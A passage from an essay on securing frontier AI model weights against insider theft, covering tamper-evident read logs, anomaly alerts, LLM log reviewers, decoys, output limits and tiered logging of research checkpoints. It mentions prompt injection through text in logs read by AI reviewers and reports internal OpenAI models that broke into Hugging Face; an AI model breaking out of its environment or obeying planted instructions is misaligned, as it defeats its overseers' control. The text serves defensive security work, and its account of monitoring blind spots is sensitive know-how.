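The locked storage should be in a different cloud account from the weights, with different administrators. An administrator of the weights can usually read every checkpoint and change who else can read them. If the same person could also delete the records or turn off logging, the log would depend on the honesty of the person whose reads are most important to record. The log's administrators don't need to read the weights, so they shouldn't have access to them.

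| Role | Weights | Read records |
|---|---|---|
| Weight administrator | Manages storage and permissions | Cannot change or delete them |
| Log administrator | No access | Runs the collector and the locked store |
| Reviewer | No access | Searches them |
| Approver outside both teams | No access | Signs off deletions and changes to what is logged |

Having separate teams administer the weights and the logs could make a cover-up much less likely. Suppose that any given employee has a 2% chance of betraying the company, which is Nevo's illustrative figure, and that five people administer both the weights and the logs. The chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. With two separate teams of five, a cover-up needs a dishonest person on each team, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. The true figure is probably higher, because one insider may recruit another and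 the calculation assumes that no one can act in both accounts. A defender should check that last assumption, since the company's login system or a parent cloud account often gives a few people power over everything.

Vought includes similar measures in the memorandum's scoring scheme. At the "Advanced" level, agencies hash their logs regularly. At the highest level, they also grant access to logs only when someone needs it and retire old logs through "two-gate approvals", which presumably require two people or offices to agree.

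### Hash chains

Write-once storage depends on the storage provider and on correct settings. A hash chain lets an auditor check the records without trusting either. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

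In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each record also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Because h(2) is calculated from h(1), and h(3) from h(2), the latest fingerprint depends on every earlier record and on the order of the records.

A toy function makes this easy to follow by hand. Each record is the number of gigabytes read, h(0) is 100, and H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the record, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The log contains reads of 40, 2,000 and 15 GB. Someone later changes the second record from 2,000 to 20.

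| Record | Original value | Original fingerprint | Altered value | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 149 | 40 | 149 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 637 | 20 | 651 |
| 3 | 15 | 819 | 15 | 256 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 651 for the second record instead of the logged 637, and so learns that the log was altered and where. The third fingerprint also changes, although nobody touched the third record.

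But a person who controls the whole log could replace the fingerprints as well as the record, making the altered chain consistent throughout. The auditor can detect this only by comparing the chain's last fingerprint, 256, with a copy of the original, 819, that the log's administrators can't change. A developer should therefore send the latest fingerprint to somebody else at short, fixed intervals, for example to a separate team and an outside auditor every hour. Records written after the last copy was sent aren't protected this way, so shorter intervals are better.

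The choice of H also matters. With the toy function, changing 2,000 to 1,003 leaves the second fingerprint at 637 because the two values differ by 997, so the alteration would go unnoticed. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible fingerprints, and no one has found a way to produce such a match.

Amazon's CloudTrail has a feature for detecting altered logs, called log file validation, which AWS tells customers to enable. It signs an hourly list of the log files' hashes, and each list refers to the previous one. The feature can detect only changes made after CloudTrail delivers the files, and someone has to run the check.

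### Merkle trees

To check one record in a hash chain, an auditor needs the records or fingerprints between it and a trusted value. A computer inside the company can do this quickly, since it can hash millions of records in seconds. But the requirement is a problem when an outsider should see only one record, for example if a developer wants to prove to a court that a certain read was in the log on a certain day without disclosing other employees' reads.

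A Merkle tree solves this by arranging the fingerprints in pairs. With four records, the software works as follows:

1. It hashes each record, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes them in pairs, which gives ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d).
3. It hashes the two results to get the root, H(ab, cd), and sends the root to the auditor that evening.

To prove later that record 3 was in the log, the developer gives the auditor the record and just two fingerprints, d and ab. The auditor hashes the record to get c, combines it with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd to get a root. If this matches the root the auditor already has, the record was in the log and nobody has changed it since.

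Each additional fingerprint in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Two fingerprints are enough for four records and 18 for 262,144, so a log of 238,419 records needs about 18. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, that proof is 576 bytes, compared with about 260 MB for the full log. A day with 45 million records needs 26 fingerprints, and a year of such days needs 34.

An auditor who has kept yesterday's root can also ask for a short proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's records, unchanged and in the same order. The developer then can't show different auditors different versions of its history, as long as the auditors compare their roots.

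### False and missing records

Cryptography can show that a record hasn't changed since the software hashed it, but not that the record was true at that moment or that the system wrote a record at all. If a program attaches the wrong job number to its request, the hash chain will preserve the wrong number. The scans of Ding's badge would have passed every check in this section, although he was in China at the time. If an administrator never enabled read logging for a bucket, the tree for that day will be complete and valid but contain no records of reads from that bucket.

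Sequence numbers reveal records that are lost on the way to the collector. Each machine numbers its records in order, so a collector that receives 4,511 and then 4,513 can detect that one is missing. The machine should also include a number that rises with each restart, or the return to record 1 will look like a gap or a duplicate. The logging system has to assign the sequence numbers when it creates the records, because numbers assigned by the collector on arrival would have no gaps even if records had been lost.

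Sequence numbers don't reveal missing records when those records come last. If a machine sends record 4,513 and then nothing, it may have had nothing more to record, or it may be broken. Heartbeats, the regular signals described earlier, solve this if each one includes the machine's latest sequence number. A heartbeat that gives 4,513 confirms that the collector has not missed a later record.

Neither method detects a read that the machine never recorded, for example because a rule didn't cover a new directory. To detect such reads, the developer needs a second source, made by a different system and controlled by different people. Examples described earlier are the key service's records for a bucket and the file system's count of opened files for a compute machine. Network byte counts can also be a second source.

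Such comparisons work best on small units, such as single machines. Suppose 1,000 machines read 1,000 TB in a day, and the storage log and the network counters normally disagree by 0.5% because of repeated requests and rounding. Across the whole cluster, the usual discrepancy is 5 TB, which would hide the theft of a 2 TB model. For one machine that reads 1 TB, the usual discrepancy is 5 GB, and an unrecorded read of 2 TB would be 400 times that.

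The Storm-0558 intrusion also shows why a second source is useful. The forged tokens had valid signatures, so checking the tokens alone found nothing wrong, but Microsoft's identity system had never issued them. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers store a record of every token they issue and look it up when someone presents the token, as Google does where possible. A developer can similarly compare every read of weights in the storage log with the list of jobs that had permission to read them.

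## How can reviewers tell a theft from ordinary bulk transfers?

Even with a complete and protected audit trail, reviewers still have to find the one read that was a theft. Most of the data in the trail belongs to bulk transfers, which are reads or copies large enough to contain a usable part of a model. Nearly all of these transfers are legitimate. Software can flag unusual reads for people to investigate, but how well this works depends heavily on how rare theft is.

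### Why almost every alert is false

Suppose a developer's systems make 10,000 large reads a month, counted after software groups the raw requests. For comparison, ByteDance's platform re-cut about 5,800 checkpoints a month. Suppose also that one read every two years is a theft and the alert software flags 90% of thefts. The table shows the results if it also flags 0.1% or 1% of legitimate reads.

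| Over two years | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Large reads | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| False alerts | 240 | 2,400 |
| Expected true alerts | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that an alert is a theft | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Alerts per month | 10 | 100 |
| Review time per month, at 30 minutes each | 5 hours | 50 hours |

About 1 in 268 reads flagged by the better system is a theft, compared with 1 in 240,000 of all reads. An alert therefore makes theft about 900 times more likely, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate (0.9 ÷ 0.001).

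Ten alerts a month are worth reviewing. Reviewing them takes about 120 hours over two years and gives a 90% chance that a reviewer will look at the theft. At $150 an hour, the work costs $18,000, far less than training a frontier model. But the reviewer also has to recognise the theft, and if reviewers recognise only half of the thefts they see, the chance of detecting it falls to 45%.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the review takes about a third of one person's working time. A large developer can staff that, but reviewers may struggle to stay attentive through 2,400 harmless cases. If they have time to open only 20 of the 100 alerts each month and choose them at random, the chance of seeing the theft drops from 90% to 18%.

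The number of false alarms also depends on whether the software scores single requests or groups of them. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google's system for detecting insiders, gives the example of a company with 10 million logged events a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 alerts a day, and analysts would soon ignore them. At the same rate, a program that scored each request separately would raise about 238 false alerts during one full checkpoint read, which consists of 238,419 requests. Grouping the requests first, as described earlier, avoids this.

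### Signals that an alert can use

Volume is the most obvious signal. The software compares how much a person has read with that person's own history and with colleagues in similar jobs. A 2 TB read stands out for someone who rarely needs weights, but it is hard to spot for a heavy user. If a researcher's jobs read a 2 TB checkpoint 40 times a month, they already account for 80 TB, and one more read adds 2.5%.

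Kantchelian and colleagues object that monitoring volume catches only egregious thefts, and only after the fact. RAND still lists jumps in throughput as an anomaly to look for, and advises totaling unusual activity across all of a user's sessions and across all users in the same period. Those totals can reveal a pattern too small to notice in any one session.

Comparing a person's activity with that of their colleagues mainly removes false alarms. If six members of a team read the same checkpoint in the week before a deadline, they probably share a reason. Google's system discards an unusual event when enough people with similar co-workers did something similar at about the same time. In Google's tests, when the system raised alerts only for the most unusual events, this filter cut false alarms more than twentyfold for requests to internal websites and services but made no noticeable difference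 for documents.

Another signal is a person's first access to a checkpoint. But a training run that saves a checkpoint every hour creates 24 new ones a day, and each person's first read of each one would set off an alert. Google's system leaves out the first access to any resource because there is no history to compare it with. A developer can avoid most of these alerts by checking whether the person has read any checkpoint of that model before. New employees and people who change teams will still set off alerts.

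The destination of a transfer is probably the strongest signal of theft. Nearly all legitimate reads go to GPU servers and backup systems that the developer can list in advance, so a read by any other machine needs an explanation. False alarms come mostly from new servers that nobody has added to the list. Reviewers can't tell from the destination what happens to the weights after they reach an approved machine, so they should also check records of egress, meaning data leaving a defined network or facility.

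A read can also conflict with the reader's assigned project or approval, but missing tickets cause false alerts. If people forget to file a ticket for 2% of legitimate reads, the developer gets 200 false alerts a month. The scheduler can prevent most of these by refusing to start a job that reads weights without a valid ticket. Even then, reviewers can't use this signal to catch someone who steals a checkpoint while working on an approved task, as Linwei Ding did with Google's chip designs.

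Resignation is a useful signal because it is rare. If 300 employees can trigger reads of model weights and 10% of them leave each year, a developer only has to check the past reads of 30 people a year. The check should go back at least a year, because a 90-day check would have missed Ding's main series of uploads. Checking people when they resign will not catch someone who steals weights and stays at the company.

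Combining signals can sharply reduce false alarms. Suppose a second signal also flags 90% of thefts, but only 5% of legitimate reads, and that the two signals make mistakes independently. Requiring both signals would cut the 240 false alerts in the first example to 12 and leave an expected 0.81 true alerts. The chance that an alert is a theft would rise from 0.4% to about 6%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a researcher who joins a new project may set off several signals at once.

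In *OrgForge-IT*, a test of AI log reviewers on invented company records, Flynt (2026) found that a rule requiring two signals could never catch a careless insider who left only one kind of evidence. It is safer to use the second signal to decide which alerts to open first, and to keep the others in the queue.

### Google's test with simulated insiders

The best public evidence on detection in a real company comes from Facade, a detection system Google has used since 2018. It monitors access to documents and database tables, as well as requests to internal systems. One neural network summarises what a person does, using their job type, length of service and closest colleagues. Other networks summarise a resource by who has opened it before. If the two summaries are far apart, the access gets a high anomaly score.

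Google had too few real thefts to train on, so the developers made artificial examples. They treated real accesses as normal and created abnormal ones by pairing one person's profile with something that another person had opened. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained this way ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(person and resource together) ÷ (P(person) × P(resource))

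In an invented log of 10,000 reads, 100 are of checkpoint X. Team A makes 500 of the 10,000 reads, so by chance it would read X five times. It reads X 90 times, so its lift, the actual count divided by the expected count, is 18. Team B makes 2,000 reads and would read X 20 times by chance, but it reads X once, for a lift of 0.05. Team B's single read gets a high anomaly score and team A's 90 reads do not, even though X accounts for only 1% of all reads.

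To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks posing as malicious insiders and looking for sensitive information outside their usual work. One of their four target areas was AI research, including model weights. Each day Facade ranked everyone by the previous week's activity. If an analyst had checked the ten highest-ranked people each day, skipping anyone checked in the past seven days, they would have caught three or four of the 15 among more than 100,000 employees.

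This is a detection rate of 20 to 27%, which is impressive for ten checks a day but far below the 90% in the calculation above. The test also assumed that analysts would recognise every insider they checked. And the volunteers deliberately searched outside their normal work, which is the behaviour that Facade looks for. Facade's developers say its main limitation is that it can't detect theft that looks like a person's everyday work.

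Facade also doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents, which make most reads of model weights. A developer would first have to connect each read to a person. Mistakes in that step would matter, because Facade's detection clearly got worse as the researchers mislabelled more of its training data. They compare mislabelling 1% of the data to having a log that names the wrong person for at least 1% of events.

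### Language models that read logs

Most other studies use synthetic data, most commonly the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which covers emails, file accesses, web browsing, logins and device use. Kantchelian and colleagues criticise it because its creators generated ordinary behaviour by random sampling. Real employees are much less predictable, so a detector may raise far more false alarms in a company than on CERT. Flynt adds that the dataset contains no records from company login services and no examples of someone gathering files on a machine over several days.

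Detectors seem to perform worse on richer data. According to Flynt, ChimeraLog's developers found that existing methods averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on ChimeraLog, their own simulated dataset. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of threats found, and 1.0 is perfect.

*DMFI* (2025) shows how a good result on CERT can mislead. Its fine-tuned language models detected about 93% of the threats in two versions of the dataset, with false-alarm rates of 0.9% and 1.1%. About 95% of their alerts were correct. Those figures imply that roughly one in six test cases was malicious. If only one in 240,000 reads were a theft, the same detector would raise more than 2,000 false alerts for each theft, and about 0.04% of its alerts would be correct.

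*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) had language models look for threats in synthetic system logs where 1% of the entries were malicious. That share is more realistic than one in six, but still 2,400 times the rate in the example.

*RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, tried at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, that uses several language models to review security logs. Each model votes on whether a log is malicious, and the votes of models that did better in earlier tests count for more. The company reports that the system reduced manual review by about 90%. Discarding 90% of logs at random would save as much work, so this figure doesn't measure how well the system detects theft.

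Lowering an already low false-alarm rate also makes little difference in the formula for weighting the votes. The formula scores each detection model from 0 to 100 by combining four measures, and in the balanced setting the false-alarm rate counts for a quarter. Cutting that rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the score by only 0.2 points, although it would reduce the reviewers' work tenfold. A developer that uses such a system to monitor reads of AI model weights should choose detection models mainly by their false-alarm rates on its own legitimate reads.

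Flynt's results support this advice. He gave ten language models 2,904 records covering 51 simulated days, including 106 records from three insiders. Among models with equally accurate final verdicts, some raised false alarms about ordinary activity about 100 times as often as others. Eight models scored the same at picking out suspicious activity, but the F1 scores for their verdicts ranged from 0.80 to 1.0. The test is small, with only three insiders, and if the F1 score counts people, missing one insider is enough to lower it from 1.0 to 0.80.

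The test also included a case in which an attacker tricked an employee by phone and then logged in to the employee's account. The weaker models detected the attack but attributed it to the employee. An AI reviewer of weight reads could make the same mistake with a stolen credential, so a person should check its reasoning against the original records before accusing anyone.

Explanations of why such a detector raised an alert may also be unreliable. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) tested explanations for detectors trained on CERT, and three of its seven runs failed to replicate.

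None of these studies tested a language model on logs of real weight reads. Anthropic plans to have AI review internal records. But for now, the evidence supports using language models to collect relevant records and rank alerts, not to close cases without a person. Logs can also contain text written by outsiders or employees, such as file names and job descriptions, and a model might follow instructions hidden in that text. Xiaohongshu's system screens logs for such attacks before a model reads them, and a developer should check that its own system does the same.

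### Decoy files

A decoy is a fake checkpoint that nobody has a reason to open. RAND suggests putting one on a poorly secured server that no employee has been given access to, and raising an alert if anyone opens the files. Most employees shouldn't know which decoys exist.

Decoys are appealing because they should attract very few innocent reads, but even a few can make most alerts false. Suppose a decoy would catch 10% of thefts, and a backup program or security scanner opens it by mistake once a month. Over two years, that makes 24 false alerts for an expected 0.1 true ones, so about 0.4% of alerts would indicate theft, no better than the alert software in the first example. If the developer excludes the known programs and innocent reads fall to one a year, the figure rises to about 5%.

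RAND notes that many experts think decoys are ineffective, but doesn't give their reasons. One likely objection is that an insider who works with a model already knows where the real weights are. Decoys should do better against people searching through systems they don't know, such as outside hackers or employees looking beyond their own projects. Storing a realistic 2 TB fake costs only $46 a month, at 2.3 cents per gigabyte. A developer can reasonably use decoys as an extra alarm, but a lack of decoy alerts is almost no evidence that nobody has copied a real checkpoint.

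### Random samples and the people who review alerts

RAND also asks for manual review of a sample of activity, chosen either at random or by some measure of risk. A random sample is a poor way to catch a single theft. If reviewers check 1% of the 10,000 reads each month, they have a 1% chance of checking a theft made in one read. If the theft is spread over 30 separate reads, they have a 26% chance of checking at least one of them (1 − 0.99^30).

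Random samples are better for measuring how much of the audit trail the developer can explain. If reviewers check 300 random reads and can match all of them to a job and an approval, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of reads lack an explanation. At 10,000 reads a month, up to 100 could still be unexplained. A sample may also reveal that a mistake in a rule stops a whole type of read from setting off alerts. Reads made directly by people are rare enough that reviewers can probably check all of them and sample the rest.

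A developer that has one theft every two years can't measure its detection rate from real thefts. It can instead run authorised tests, in which a security team copies a dummy checkpoint and records whether anyone notices. RAND includes both automated and manual tests of this kind in SL4, the second-highest of its five security levels. SL4 is designed to stop most operations by leading state hacking groups. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 18, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

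Alerts need a clear route from software to people. At Xiaohongshu, the system sends serious cases to either regular security engineers or more experienced specialists. A similar arrangement for weights could have three stages:

1. Software looks for a job, an approval and a known machine that explain the read, and attaches the records to the alert.
2. A security analyst who has no access to the weights checks them, and asks the project's manager about anything missing.
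3. If the read remains unexplained, the analyst passes the case to an investigator, who preserves the person's records and decides with legal staff when to interview them.

As the Ding case showed, the analyst should look at the person's other reads before accepting an explanation, because the person who can most easily explain a read is often the person under suspicion. Nobody should review their own alerts or those of a close colleague.

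Grouping alerts by person, and ranking people instead of single events, also makes review easier because analysts can learn about someone's work once and then judge a week of their activity together. In Google's experience, analysts tire when they move between unrelated events. Facade's simulated analysts also found more of the insiders when they waited seven days before checking the same person again, because people who rank highly one day tend to rank highly the next.

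### Detection compared with transfer time

An investigation that takes a day can't stop a copy that takes half an hour. The time needed to move a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

| Connection | 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter | The same model at 4 bits (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
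| 100 Gbit/s | 2.7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |

These times assume that the connection runs at full speed, so real transfers take somewhat longer. Amazon's CloudTrail records typically arrive within five minutes, and in that time a 10 Gbit/s connection can move 375 GB. If software needs another five minutes to recognise the problem and cut the connection, the total rises to 750 GB. By then the whole 4-bit version would have been copied, but less than half of the 16-bit model.

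The way the software groups requests can delay an alert further. If it waits for a 30-minute pause before treating a read as finished, the alert for a 27-minute copy arrives almost an hour after the copy began. A developer should check that alerts use a running total while the read is in progress.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) divides thefts by speed. Some finish before a person can react, some take days or weeks, and others take so many months or years that the model may have lost its value by the end. Alerts reviewed by people can interrupt a theft that takes days or weeks. They can only help reconstruct a very fast one, unless the weights stay on a machine inside the company for a while before leaving it.

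Stopping fast thefts requires automatic blocking, which makes false alarms more disruptive. With ten false alerts a month, the software would interrupt ten legitimate jobs, some of which might occupy thousands of GPUs. A sensible compromise is to block automatically only on the most reliable signal, such as a full read by an unlisted machine, and leave the other alerts for reviewers to assess.

Requiring approval in advance removes the need to detect a theft while the copy is under way. At SL3, the security level RAND designed to stop cybercrime groups and insiders, several people must approve each full copy of the weights, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Software can then block any unapproved copy, and reviewers have far fewer legitimate copies to examine.

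### Limits on output

Weights could also leave through channels that storage logs do not record, so a developer can limit how much data a protected system sends out. In one of RAND's proposals, researchers may send unlimited code and data to a server that holds the weights and run any code there, but the server's total output must stay very small, for example below 1% of the size of the weights per year.

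RAND's example is a limit of 400 KB an hour. It describes this as about 100 bits a second, but the correct conversion is about 890:

400,000 bytes × 8 ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 889 bits per second

The RAND figure is close to the number of bytes per second (111), so it may come from confusing the two units. The limit is strict either way. At 400 KB an hour, the server can send 3.5 GB a year, or less than 0.2% of a 2 TB model. Moving the whole model would take about 570 years, compared with 27 minutes over an unrestricted 10 Gbit/s connection. Even the 4-bit version would take more than 140 years. Monthly reviews would then be frequent enough, because hardly any data could leave between reviews.

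RAND also suggests that approved researchers could each have a quota of 1 GB a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. This is much looser than the hourly limit, which allows only about 290 MB a month for the whole server. One account's quota looks harmless, but the total does not:

1 GB × 12 months × 50 accounts = 600 GB per year

| Accounts using their full quota | Output per year | Time to move 2 TB | Time to move 0.5 TB |
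|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 GB | 167 years | 42 years |
| 5 | 60 GB | 33 years | 8 years |
| 50 | 600 GB | 3.3 years | 10 months |

A year's output from all 50 accounts is 600 GB, or 30% of the 2 TB model. That is more than a complete 4-bit copy and 30 times the 1% target of 20 GB. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but one intruder or faulty program might control many accounts, so a developer must track the total across all accounts as well as each account's share. To keep the total within 20 GB a year, it would have to limit each account to about 33 MB a month.

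Even that may be too generous. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only 4 bits per parameter, and that perhaps 25% of some models might be enough for dangerous capabilities. It recommends treating the useful size of a model as at most a tenth of its actual size. For a 2 TB model, that is 200 GB. Taking 1% of that a year gives 2 GB, or about 3 MB per account each month.

At SL4, RAND would enforce a limit in hardware, for example with low-capacity cables, on every continuous connection out of the protected system. Software limits are easier to adjust, but an administrator may be able to change the code that enforces them.

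The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Which view is right probably depends on the work. A researcher who needs only test scores may never reach 33 MB a month, but one who studies a model's internal calculations can produce gigabytes in an afternoon, and would have to analyse them on the protected server. Before choosing a limit, a developer can record how much data each kind of project sends out over a few months and see which projects the limit would stop.

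## How far should logging extend to research checkpoints and other research artifacts?

Alerts, reviews and output limits protect only the files a developer has decided to cover. The deployed model is an obvious choice, but research teams also keep hundreds or thousands of research artifacts, such as checkpoints, fine-tunes, adapters and other files made for experiments rather than deployment. Some would be nearly worthless to a thief, but others have all the deployed model's abilities without any of its safeguards.

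### What research teams store

| Artifact | What it is | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoint | The weights at some point before training ends | Anything from almost nothing to nearly the finished model |
| Base model | The model after pre-training on text, before it learns to follow instructions or refuse requests | The full underlying ability, with no refusals to remove |
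| Helpful-only version | A model that follows instructions but lacks trained refusals | A ready-to-use model that answers dangerous requests |
| Model organism | A model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it | Usually most of the ability of its source model, with less reliable behaviour |
| Specialist version | A model with extra training in a field such as hacking or biology | Possibly more dangerous ability than the deployed model has |
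| Quantised copy | The same model with fewer bits per weight | Nearly the same ability in perhaps a quarter of the space |
| Adapter | A small file of changes to apply to a larger model | Whatever the changes add, for someone who also has the larger model |
| Optimiser state | Statistics that training software needs to continue a run | Easier further training, for someone who also has the weights |
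| Stored activations | Numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text | Clues about how the model works, and sometimes part of the weights |

The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives recent examples of specialist versions of models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Cyber to be better at hacking and gave it fewer restrictions, so that approved defenders could use it. Developers also train models on material such as biological data to learn how dangerous a model could become after release. A thief might prefer the weights of such a model to those of the deployed one.

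A file labelled "training state" can contain two usable models. *Goku* (2025), which describes a family of video-generation models, lists the contents of a saved training state as the weights, a running average of the weights, the optimiser state and the random-number settings. The running average is itself a usable model. A developer that exempts such files from logging because of their name would not record reads of either model.

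Stored activations need similar care because they can reveal weights. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, so someone with enough matching inputs and outputs can solve for that table. A large store that holds both the inputs and outputs of a layer should therefore be treated as weights. A small sample from one point in the network reveals much less.

Adapters are small because of the way they represent a change. Instead of storing a new version of a large table W, the common method (called LoRA) stores two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to the original:

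new W = W + B × A

If W has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, it contains about 268 million numbers. With a thickness of 16, B and A together contain 524,288 numbers, about 0.2% as many as W. An adapter that changes every large table of an 800 GB model in this way takes up about 1.6 GB.

### Why research copies may need the same log

A model has the same capabilities whether its weights are stored in a research folder or on a production server. RAND lists the research environment as one of five places where developers need to protect weights, and warns that one less secure copy is enough for a theft, however well the developer guards the others.

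At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may have made untracked copies of the weights, but its requirements still apply to every copy. The developer must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, researchers cannot make extra copies on their own. The developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed locations, one of which may serve research.

A search for known hashes finds only exact copies of a checkpoint, because quantising or re-cutting it changes the hashes. The system that Wan and colleagues describe works with several training frameworks and types of storage, so the same weights can soon exist in many forms. A developer should also search for common weight formats and unusually large files, and have each conversion job register what it writes.

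Research copies may also lack safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails. The incident confirms that developers run very capable models without guardrails internally, although it did not involve theft of the models' weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that a developer may never evaluate some internal versions because it doesn't plan to release them. It argues that any internal model riskier than the company's best public model should get stronger security by default.

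An individual with no training experience would gain much more than a skilled group by stealing the helpful-only version instead of the deployed model. The skilled group would save only some work, because, as Nevo points out, a new owner can fine-tune away refusals. The deployed model's refusals are therefore a poor reason to log it less strictly than its research versions.

### The case for a narrower scope

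Research produces a great many files. The smallest model in Pythia, a suite of open models built for studying training, has 154 checkpoints, according to *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025). That model has 14 million parameters, so each checkpoint takes about 28 MB at 16 bits per parameter. The suite also includes nine more training runs of this model with different random starting points. If each run kept as many checkpoints, this model alone would have 1,540. At the same precision, 154 checkpoints of the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, would take up 3.7 TB.

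Longer runs can leave even more checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the checkpoints it used from OLMo 3, a newer open model whose first training stage ran for about 1.41 million steps. Some of them are 1,000 steps apart. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would produce about 1,400 from the first stage alone, which would take up about 20 TB for a model with 7 billion parameters.

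Many research artifacts pose little danger. RAND leaves research on smaller models out of its main focus and excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure. It also sees no value in protecting particular copies of a model that anyone can download. The rule about covering every copy therefore doesn't extend to every file a research team creates.

Unfinished checkpoints also tend to perform worse than their amount of training suggests. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models from complete training runs of 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general tasks and mathematics. One likely reason is that training normally makes progressively smaller adjustments towards the end, and the checkpoints had not reached that stage.

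This result supports less scrutiny only for early checkpoints. After the first stage of training, OLMo 3 had just 47,600 steps left in the second stage and 11,921 in the third. A checkpoint from the end of the first stage was therefore about 96% of the way through the training steps, although steps in different stages may not involve equal amounts of work. A thief with that checkpoint could finish the training at a small fraction of the original cost.

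The most serious objection is that research would slow down. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, don't meet its SL3 rules because they give the user full access to the weights. As alternatives, it suggests a server with limited output for at most 100 people, or an isolated network for at most 50, where researchers can run any code but can't carry data out. It describes the isolated network as costly and difficult to scale. At SL4 and SL5, RAND's experts most disputed the measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

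In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about protecting the methods behind AI models. They find that the higher levels of protection require substantial restrictions on ordinary research practices. They also note that experimental systems can contain valuable methods. A series of checkpoints may reveal such methods even when no single checkpoint is dangerous.

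### Recording a read and restricting it

Most of these drawbacks come from restricting access rather than recording it. An interpretability researcher can load a model with the usual software while the storage service logs the read in the background. Logging a full read costs a few cents to a few dollars, so having many checkpoints is no reason to leave their reads out of the log.

Approvals are far more burdensome than logging because they take up people's time. Suppose 30 researchers each start 20 jobs a month that read sensitive weights. If each job needs an approval that takes two people ten minutes each, the team spends 200 hours a month on approvals. If each approval instead covers a project for several weeks and a researcher needs two a month, the total falls to 20 hours.

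A developer should therefore log reads of all unpublished weights in the same way, keep those logs for the same length of time, and vary only the approvals and reviews. This also limits the damage from a wrong classification. If an adapter that seemed harmless turns out to be dangerous, the reviewer can look up everyone who has read it.

When a researcher uses interpretability software with full access to the weights, the log can't show whether the researcher then copied them from the computer's memory. So for the most sensitive models, the developer also needs a server with limited output. Researchers can do other work on open suites such as Pythia, which don't need this protection. *Pythia* (2023) reports that researchers can match each checkpoint to the exact data the model had seen by then, which makes the suite useful for studying training.

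### A worked example with 371 artifacts

Suppose a developer has an unpublished base model called Heron, with 400 billion parameters. The project also has 150 intermediate checkpoints saved at equal intervals, 20 fine-tunes and 200 adapters. At 16 bits per parameter, Heron takes up 800 GB, as does each checkpoint and fine-tune. Each adapter takes up 1.6 GB. The whole collection comes to about 137 TB.

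The developer uses three tiers. All three have the same read log.

| Tier | Which artifacts belong in it | Approval | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Close to the finished model in dangerous abilities, or less capable but trained to help with dangerous requests | For each person and project, with an end date | Every unexplained read, and every read that a person makes directly |
| Standard | Clearly weaker, but still better than models anyone can download | Membership of the project | Reads by unlisted machines, and a monthly sample |
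| Basic | No better in dangerous areas than models anyone can download | None beyond ordinary permissions | Only during an investigation |

Missing safeguards change a model's tier only in the middle of the capability range. Near the top, refusals don't lower the tier because a skilled thief can remove them. At the bottom, a thief could download an equally dangerous model instead of stealing one. Intermediate checkpoints also lack refusals, but they don't count as trained to help because they haven't learned to follow instructions.

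The developer doesn't need to test all 150 checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 per model to study the order in which skills emerge, and a similar number is a reasonable start. Suppose tests show that Heron was no better than downloadable models until 20% of the way through training, and clearly weaker than the finished model until 60%. The first 30 checkpoints would go in the Basic tier, the next 60 in Standard and the last 60 in High. Since some abilities may appear suddenly, the developer should test more checkpoints near the two boundaries.

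For other artifacts, the starting point is inheritance:

starting tier of a new file = highest tier of any weight file that its job read

The scheduler and storage records already show what a job read and which large files it wrote, so software can apply this rule automatically. If one job turns Heron into a helpful-only model and another quantises that model to 4 bits, the 200 GB result is still High. A file made by merging two models takes the higher of their tiers. Test scores and charts don't inherit a tier, because otherwise nearly every file in the company would be in the top one.

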